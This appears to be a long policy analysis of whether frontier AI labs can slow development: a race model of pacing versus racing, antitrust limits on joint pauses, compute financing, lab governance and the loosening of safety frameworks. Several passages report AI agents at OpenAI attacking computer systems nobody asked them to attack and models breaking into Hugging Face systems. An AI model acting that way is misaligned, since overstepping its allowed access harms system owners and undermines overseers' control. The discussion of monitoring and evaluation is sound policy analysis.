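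The lower cutoff, 3%, is the profit growth that each company gives up when both slow from full speed to *g*. Restraint becomes possible at this level of hazard, where pacing and racing are worth the same. The upper cutoff, 5%, is the profit growth that a company gives up when it slows alone. It is higher because the rival's progress keeps reducing the company's profit. Racing remains stable until the hazard passes this upper cutoff. The gap between the cutoffs, (1 − *g*)*β*, is widest where companies lose most from a rival's progress.

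Companies in this model care about disaster only because it ends their profits. If racing carried a 2% chance of disaster each year, they would still race, even though the chance of disaster over 20 years would be 33%. A risk too small to restrain the two companies could still be far larger than the public would accept. If the companies also cared about harm to other people, they would be more willing to hold back.

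### What makes restraint easier

A greater hazard favors pacing. More patience does too, provided the danger grows as the race goes on. Faster safety progress also helps, because pacing then gives up less growth. With a constant hazard, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs in the example from 3% and 5% to 1.2% and 2%.

Yet safety research could advance almost as fast as capability without ending the race. The firms would then pull ahead of the threshold very slowly, so slowing down would avoid little danger, but a firm would also give up little by doing it. Suppose the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. Under the paper's formulas, racing is stable in the example with *g* at 0.5 if each year's worth of distance adds less than about 1.2 percentage points to the yearly hazard. As *g* approaches 1, that limit falls to 0.4 points, so racing can still be stable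 if the hazard rises slowly enough.

Companies can also wait too long to hold back. If they are already above the threshold, they must pause while safety catches up, and during the pause their profits stop growing but the danger continues. With a constant 4% hazard, the companies in the example would pause for up to about two years, but they would keep racing if safety needed longer to catch up.

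The pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study also requires the leader to let its rival catch up. The follower races until the two are level, and they advance together only after that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. A company in the lead would prefer a deal that kept every company in its current position, but a follower has less reason to sign one.

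### Work that rivals cannot see

In the analysis so far, each company can see its rival's progress and respond immediately. But AI companies build and use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag during which a new model is invisible to the rival and brings in neither profit nor risk. A company can race in secret during the lag, and it keeps its lead even after the rival finds out and starts racing too. With a six-month lag and *g* at 0.5, that lead equals three months of full-speed work.

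Between the two cutoffs, companies can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. In the example, with a constant hazard, the longest tolerable lag is about nine years at a hazard of 4% and about nine months at 3.1%. Secrecy therefore matters most when companies are barely willing to cooperate. These lags are long because the example uses slow growth. If every rate in it were ten times higher, including the discount rate and the hazard, the nine-year lag would shrink to about eleven months and the nine-month lag to about four weeks. Above the upper cutoff, companies can sustain pacing however long the lag.

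In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, information usually made the race more dangerous, but each team chose its safety level only once. Companies that keep adjusting their speed can also use what they learn to reward restraint and respond to a breach.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines trust and monitoring in a race where a firm that stops cannot start again. If monitoring is very noisy, a firm that stops can't count on its rival noticing in time to stop as well. Both may then race until disaster, which is certain to come. If monitoring is precise enough, they always stop eventually, though each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. Two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever if each strongly trusts that the other is rational.

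As a remedy, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside experts with the same continuing access to a company as its employees. They would come from organizations such as METR, which assesses AI models for dangerous abilities, and would check safety commitments, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

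Evaluators can shorten the lag only if their findings reach the other companies quickly. If an evaluator discovers a secret training run and tells only the company's own board, the discovery gives rivals no chance to respond. Ordinary audits have the same limitation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026. Such measures could improve each company's conduct without revealing to its rivals how fast it is moving.

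### More companies, and more opinions about the danger

The real industry has more than two companies. On September 12, 2026, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). That left out other companies that could catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most capable firm. If the same held for a larger group, one company outside the deal could undo its benefit. Once that company had passed the others, the companies holding back would be giving up profit without reducing the danger.

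The companies also need to roughly agree about the danger. Suppose Company A believes the risks of 30% and 60% in the opening table, while B believes they are 10% and 20%. B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it should race too, because it gets 0.8 by racing and 0.7 by slowing. One optimistic company can therefore lead both to race, even if the other is right about the danger.

A visible accident can bring competitors' opinions about the danger closer together. In his essay, Amodei described a recent incident in which a large group of AI agents at OpenAI attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and he urged every frontier lab to act as if it had happened to them. If other companies accepted that, their estimates of the hazard would rise, perhaps far enough to make pacing possible. They could instead decide that OpenAI had been careless and that their own models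 were safe.

An earlier appeal shows how hard it is to tell which region companies are in. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes this to a lack of confidence that others would follow, which would put the labs in the region where either outcome is stable. But Amodei wrote in 2026 that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then. A company that held that view would have kept going even if it had trusted its rivals to pause.

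This also casts doubt on the assumption that safety progresses at a fixed speed whatever the companies do. They could speed it up by spending more on it, and better models may give researchers more to study. There is also no agreed measure of how capable a model can be before it passes the safety threshold, so two companies could both promise to stay below the threshold and then disagree about where it was.

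New competitors also make it harder to hold back. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how quickly a follower six months behind could catch a leader that had stopped. The paper is about two rival countries, but the mechanism also applies to companies. At first, the follower gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Fewer ideas spread as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. A leader could therefore pause for a while without losing first place, but not indefinitely.

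### What the companies would have to agree on

A real agreement would need to state what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic set out these conditions in an essay that Felstead discusses, and wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region would take that position, but so might a company that expected its rivals to refuse.

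In the most developed proposal, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause work on it and notify the other companies, which would pause work on similar models. Work would resume once the developers had investigated the problem and met agreed safety standards. The tests give companies a practical substitute for the safety threshold in the theoretical model, but its reliability depends on how well the tests detect dangerous capabilities.

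They would also have to decide what to verify. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can check research, but *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that limiting computing power alone would not pause progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 ways governments could check research, and counts OpenAI and Anthropic among the organizations that would need the closest attention because of their expertise and resources. Companies would probably need outside inspectors to do similar checks, since few would let a rival's staff read their research plans.

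Monitoring would also have to improve over the course of an agreement. Gan assumes that both sides keep adding computing power during a pause. After two years, the follower in the example could catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12, leaving much less time to detect and respond to a secret advance. With fixed monitoring costs, the agreement could hold for about 19 months. Halving those costs would extend this to almost 32 months, while doubling them would prevent the agreement from starting. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and can't predict how long a pact between companies would last, but they illustrate how a deal that is safe at first may become unsafe even if nobody breaks it. Limiting purchases of new chips would slow that change.

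### Whether competition law allows it

In the United States, an agreement among rivals to slow down could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main competition statute, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they treat some kinds of agreement as illegal whatever the justification, and agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example. A joint pause is similar in form, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

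Felstead, a competition-law researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that the legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. If each decides for itself, there is no agreement to prosecute. A formal pact carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. The features that would make a pause trustworthy, such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

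A safety defense might fail even in a court willing to weigh benefits against harms. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause meant to prevent catastrophe, since the people at risk are mostly not the companies' customers. But a company's lawyers would have to advise it before any court had ruled on such a pause, and the company would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

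Competitors have little official guidance on when they may cooperate. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since asked for comments on a replacement, according to the American Action Forum, a policy institute. Companies can ask either agency to review a plan, but the answer often takes months, according to the legal publication Just Security. Some cooperation continues through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, does not belong to it, and neither does any startup.

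On September 18, 2026, six days after the labs endorsed a slower pace, four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that the companies did not need to wait for one.

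*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs treat that exchange as evidence that the companies knew the risk and went ahead. The plaintiffs cite public statements and press reports but no internal documents, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". OpenAI's policy chief had also said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. But endorsing a slower pace and discussing safety is much less than agreeing to a pact that sets speeds and penalties, and the plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies agreed to anything.

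If a company gave up a planned pause because of such a lawsuit, the cause would be antitrust law, and not necessarily pressure from its investors or rivals. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which was responsible, since a company that never wanted to pause could also cite legal risk.

The legal problem would largely disappear if Congress required the companies to stop at specified levels of danger, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), even the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or a federal agency to regulate AI.

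## How does investment press on a company that wants to slow down?

A company that paused on its own would run little antitrust risk, because it would need no agreement with its rivals, but it would still have to pay its bills. Frontier labs commit to buying computing capacity years ahead and expect revenue from better models to pay for it. If a pause delays that revenue but not the bills, a lab may not be able to afford the pause.

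### Computers first, revenue later

The companies that own the largest data centers spend the most. Banks forecast that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent, Alphabet, will together make capital investments of about $795 billion in 2026 and nearly $1.08 trillion in 2027, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026). The Bank of England expects such companies to more than double their AI-related bond sales in 2026, to over $305 billion, or about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports a total of slightly more than $4 trillion, which also counts existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees.

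Anthropic rents most of its computing power from companies like these. It disclosed the terms on October 26, 2026, in its S-1, the registration statement for its first sale of shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.28 billion.

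Anthropic owes much of this money no matter how little capacity it uses, while many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic told prospective investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

That growth depends partly on new models, because customers can switch to a rival with a better one. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% from the second quarter to the third, to $16.8 billion. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, considered this a poor result and blamed it largely on Anthropic's models having lost ground to OpenAI's. If he is right, Anthropic still grew that much despite having lost ground. We can't tell from one quarter what would happen to a lab that released nothing new for a year.

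### A worked example

Suppose a lab has revenue of $40 billion this year and has committed to spending $60 billion on computing next year. If it keeps releasing better models, its revenue will double to $80 billion, which is enough to cover the commitment. If it pauses development, its revenue will grow by only 25%, to $50 billion, leaving it $10 billion short. These figures are invented and leave out salaries and all other costs.

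| Next year, in $ billions | Revenue | Computing bill | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Pause, no commitments cancelled | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| Pause, 25 of commitments cancelled | 50 | 35 | 15 |

The pause costs the lab $30 billion of revenue in both cases. The amount of spending it can cancel determines whether it ends the year with a gap or a surplus. To break even, it must cancel $10 billion, a sixth of its commitments. If it can't, it has to draw on savings, borrow, sell shares or end the pause. A lab with $30 billion in the bank could cover the same gap for three years. A lab with no savings would soon need new money from investors, who could refuse unless the pause ended.

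The 25% growth rate depends on what rivals do. If every lab paused, customers would have no newer model to switch to, so revenue might grow faster. If the lab cancelled nothing, it would break even at 50% growth. A company that couldn't afford to pause alone might therefore be able to afford a joint pause.

### How much Anthropic could cancel

Three of Anthropic's largest contracts are very hard to leave. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. The payments fall due only as the suppliers deliver that capacity. The contracts run until 2033 for Google and Microsoft and 2036 for Amazon. Anthropic can end them only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach, according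 to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI, which is both a supplier and a rival, are much easier to cancel. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion under them, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. But after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice.

By a rough calculation, the Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums come to about $37 billion a year if spread evenly over their terms, and the SpaceXAI contracts would add another $37 billion. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its level in the third quarter of 2026, it would bring in $67 billion a year, $7 billion less than it would owe these four suppliers. Canceling the SpaceXAI contracts would leave it $30 billion for everything else.

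The actual payments won't be even and will probably rise as suppliers deliver more capacity. The calculation also leaves out chip leases, smaller cloud contracts and a further $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for computing on Google's chips, to be delivered between 2028 and 2031. A pause beginning in 2027 would therefore be easier to afford than one beginning in 2029, unless revenue had grown greatly by 2029.

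Anthropic also holds $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised, and in the first half of 2026 it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company in that position doesn't need investors' permission to get through a slow year.

OpenAI was in a weaker position in 2025, the latest year with full results. It had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to press reports of its audited accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, also one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. A lab losing $21 billion a year has to keep raising money, and investors can stop a pause by declining to fund it.

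### Financing that shrinks when growth slows

Some of Anthropic's suppliers have promised it more money, on conditions that a pause could make hard to meet. Google will provide up to $20 billion by the end of 2030, but can defer some of it if Anthropic misses targets for revenue over the previous twelve months. Anthropic says it has always exceeded those targets. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion steps, each dependent on reaching a milestone for computing capacity. These terms don't forbid a pause, but a company whose growth slowed could lose access to both sources of money when it started to need them.

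Anthropic's arrangement with the chip company Broadcom would be more useful during a pause. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, in place of cash rent for chips (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt every quarter instead of paying, so a $1 billion note grows to about $1.09 billion in a year. Anthropic could save cash at first, but a long pause would leave it with a larger debt to repay from smaller revenue.

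According to the research group Epoch AI, Broadcom and Google have agreed to absorb some of the losses if Anthropic stops paying, which makes lenders willing to finance Anthropic's computing more cheaply. Both suppliers gain when Anthropic uses more of Google's chips. A supplier that has sold to Anthropic, bought its shares and guaranteed its debts has several reasons to want it to keep growing.

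The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 26, 2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It warned that stress in one part of the financial system was becoming more likely to spread to others. The Bank took no position on slowing AI, but its warning implies that an abrupt halt could hurt lenders and savers with no direct stake in a frontier lab, which would give more people a reason to oppose it.

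### What markets did in September 2026

Share prices fell on Monday, September 14, after Amodei and other AI leaders called for slower development over the weekend. Chip makers' shares fell most. Erik Kratz, a wealth manager, told Reuters that these companies were the most exposed to a slowdown in AI's progress. The fall was small compared with earlier gains. The main index of American chip shares was still up nearly 60% for the year, and the S&P 500, a broad index of large American companies, was only about 2% below its record.

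This reaction is a poor guide to what would happen if companies paused. Investors had heard only proposals, and President Trump dismissed the dangers of AI as "a hoax" on the same Monday. Chuck Carlson, who runs an investment firm, told Reuters that the problem would begin if companies canceled orders and data centers. AFP's *Slow the AI race* (2026) noted that AI optimism had been the main driver of share prices over the previous year. A halt that investors believed in might therefore cause much larger losses.

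The falls also hit the labs' suppliers more directly than the labs, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares. Once the labs go public, Carlson expects shareholders to demand continued growth. Even shareholders without votes can apply that pressure by selling, which lowers the share price. A company worth $500 billion that wants to raise $10 billion must sell new shares equal to 2% of its value. If a pause halves its value, it must sell shares equal to 4%, which reduces existing owners' percentage of the company further.

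The company's staff are paid partly in shares, so a lower share price also reduces their pay. A researcher whose shares have lost half their value has a reason to join a rival that is still growing. The rival would then gain people who know how to build the next model, and the company that paused might struggle to restart. Some researchers would accept the loss because they wanted the pause, but the company can't know in advance how many.

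### Could a pause increase profits?

Companies can also have financial reasons to slow down. *'개발 속도 조절' 주장하지만 속셈은 복잡한 美 AI기업들* (정, 2026), a Korean news report on an analysis by The Wall Street Journal, notes that slower competition would let AI companies spend less on training new models while still earning money from products already released. Higher profits would be especially welcome to a company about to go public.

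Slowing down could save a company a lot of money. By Kahn's account, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models in the first half of 2026, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. Zinner puts its total computing costs lower, at about $9 billion, or 55% of revenue, so the two figures must cover different things. In both accounts, most of the money went to research.

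But pausing research saves money only if the company can cancel the computing or find another use for it. Anthropic would owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimum payments even if it trained nothing. It could use the idle chips to serve more customers, which would slow development while expanding deployment. In the worked example, suppose $30 billion of the $60 billion was for training, and the lab could earn back half of that by selling the capacity to customers. The extra $15 billion would turn the $10 billion gap into a $5 billion surplus.

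A lab that paused alone could probably find customers for its spare computing capacity, but it would lose some of its existing customers to rivals with newer models. It would keep more of them in a joint pause, but every lab would then have spare chips at once, and the price of computing would probably fall. The savings argument is therefore strongest for a joint pause that labs can plan for before they sign the next round of contracts.

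Companies' motives for supporting a slowdown are harder to judge when they might profit from it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that nobody should pretend the companies' motives were altruistic, and that they could agree among themselves not to build superintelligence if they thought it dangerous. OpenAI said it postponed its share sale until 2027 for safety reasons, but The New York Times had reported in June that the company was already considering a delay because of concerns about its valuation. Neither point shows that the warnings about AI are false, and a company can believe that a slowdown is necessary while also expecting to make money from it.

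### Who could order a pause at Anthropic

Anthropic has arranged its shares so that outside investors have little formal power. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. A single special share, held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors.

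Members of the public will be able to buy shares with one vote each, but the founders can always outvote them. Business partners mainly hold shares with no vote. The founders needed the special share because they own little of the company. Amodei has about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Investors did choose one of the seven directors before the planned share sale, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

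The trust's majority could therefore vote for a pause even if every outside shareholder objected. But the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

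Investors can't order Anthropic to keep developing AI, and its reserves would let it survive a short pause. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, and will adopt the rest of Amodei's pacing plan only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up AI development. Fear of losing to rivals seems to be a bigger obstacle to a pause at Anthropic than pressure from its owners, at least in 2026.

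### Who could order one at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls it. Since a reorganization in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint and remove the directors of the company that runs the business. At that point the foundation owned about 26% of the company, Microsoft owned about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Later share sales change those percentages, but the foundation's right to choose directors doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

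A safety committee at the foundation can block a model's release, even if OpenAI's own rules would allow it. But the foundation would probably have to work through the company's directors, or replace them, to halt the training of a new model. This may be hard because the foundation's board and the company's board had almost the same members when the new structure began.

Investors influenced OpenAI's reorganization. In 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but kept the right to reduce it to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't reorganize by the end of the year. OpenAI finished reorganizing two months before the deadline. It had other reasons to do so, and the nonprofit kept control, so investors didn't simply dictate the result. But OpenAI was losing money, and up to $20 billion in funding depended on a decision about its own governance. Investors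 could attach a similar condition to the release of a new model.

### What directors may put before profit

American company law gives directors more freedom to slow down than people often assume. Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of other people the company's conduct affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

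A director who voted for a costly pause on those grounds would have a strong defense against a lawsuit. Courts accept such a decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and reached a result that a person of sound judgment could approve. The same rule would usually protect a decision to keep racing. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance directors strike, so members of the public who think a company is endangering them can't use this law to stop it.

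OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on questions of safety and security, where they must consider only the company's mission and not shareholders' returns. OpenAI agreed to this with the attorneys general of Delaware and California as part of its 2025 reorganization. The duty would matter most if a model were both dangerous and profitable. It depends on the directors treating a decision about such a model as a safety question, and on the attorneys general stepping in if they don't.

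Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation. Alphabet's directors can delay a model because an accident might ruin the company's reputation or lead to enormous lawsuits, and judges rarely second-guess such decisions. The directors have less freedom to say openly that shareholders' returns don't matter. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a measure that the two controlling shareholders of Craigslist, a classified ads website, had adopted to protect its community culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. The court reasoned that the two had chosen to run a for-profit company, so they could not defend the measure by rejecting the aim of making money for its shareholders.

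### The dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

Legal power did not protect OpenAI's board in November 2023. The nonprofit's directors controlled the whole organization and had no duty to make money for investors. On November 17 they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They did not give slowing AI as their reason, and a law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to the decision.

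Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board that dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within three days of the dismissal, it had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take Microsoft's offer unless the directors resigned. Five days after the dismissal, Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

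Employees signed partly because the crisis threatened a planned sale of some of their shares, in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. But many of them also trusted Altman, and the directors had explained very little. It is impossible to know how many would have signed without the share sale.

The pressure that defeated the board could also defeat a decision to slow AI, though the board had not made one. A large investor with its own computers can offer a lab's staff another place to continue their work, and a board can't develop or safeguard much without staff. Directors who paused because of a danger they could demonstrate might keep more of their staff than the directors of 2023 did, especially if no rival offered to continue the paused work.

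## Have AI companies held back when rivals moved ahead?

Frontier labs wrote rules for stopping their own development years before their leaders asked to be slowed down. These safety frameworks set out which dangers a lab tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The rules are hardest to keep when a rival releases a dangerous model without equal safeguards, because the careful company loses business and the public faces the danger anyway.

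### What the frameworks say about a reckless rival

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated September 19, 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). Higher levels required stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever it could build a model that it couldn't yet protect to the required level. In a footnote, it added that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one.

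In version 2.2 of its policy, dated May 14, 2025, Anthropic still promised to pause training if its security wasn't ready, but by then it had added an exception in another footnote. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that its own model would add little to the risk. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The policy's change log doesn't list this footnote.

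The two footnotes measure risk differently. Suppose a rival's unprotected model gives attackers a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, and a second unprotected model would raise that to 5.5%. The second model is as dangerous as the rival's when judged alone, but it adds only half a percentage point to the existing risk. If ten companies in turn each added half a point, the chance would double to 10%, and none of them could reduce it much by restoring its own safeguards.

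Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on February 24, 2026, and dropped its general promise to pause. Under version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on July 8, Anthropic's promises about delay depend on what rivals do.

| When Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
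| Strong evidence that every rival with one can make such an argument | Delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A rival has one and cannot make such an argument | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

Even the promises in the first two rows apply only to extremely advanced AI. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Its commitments to keep protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, and to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, don't depend on what rivals do.

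OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it on April 15, 2025. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

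Fortune reported that the clause drew criticism at the time. Its conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2025 footnote in that they require a public admission, but both measure risk by what one company adds. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met its conditions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership makes the final decisions on safeguards, with oversight from a board committee. In May 2026 OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

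In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, since revised, Google DeepMind described its protective measures as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. In 2026, the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

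By mid-2025, all three companies had given themselves the option to do less if rivals did less. None has announced using it.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

In the post announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

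Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favored growth over safety, and said one company might be unable to provide the protection its higher safety levels would require. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Elsewhere Anthropic put more weight on rivals. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a statement that attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its new policy, Anthropic argues on public safety grounds that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It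 added that this situation "has not yet arisen".

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But the post concedes that readers could easily have thought the commitments were binding. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders did think so and concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz thought that blaming competitive pressure oversimplified the decision but wasn't wrong.

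### Less time to test

Companies can also give way to competition without changing any promise, by testing less before each release. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine its newest models, down from months in the past. That same month, OpenAI said it was building automated tests to keep up with more frequent model improvements, alongside deeper examinations by experts. Automated tests can check more in less time, so shorter testing isn't necessarily worse, but they miss problems their designers didn't think to look for.

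In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed lapses in its own testing. It had completed one round of tests three days late and run others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It considered the added risk minimal. It then lengthened the maximum interval between rounds from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had forced staff to test often instead of thoroughly. That reason is plausible, but the change also meant a model could improve for longer between full rounds of tests.

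Safety reports have sometimes come late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model several weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying that the model was not at the frontier. When a report is late, outsiders can't check the company's tests before people start using the model, though the company may still have run the tests. OpenAI did better with its most dangerous model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated the day of the model's launch and includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and the safety lab Apollo Research.

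### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI came closest to a real pause in development in the weeks before that launch. Its models had recently broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

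Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this type of training, a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers did smaller runs to check the models' behavior and the company's safeguards.

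OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring its models took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A rival that skipped the monitoring could therefore do about a fifth more of that work with the same chips.

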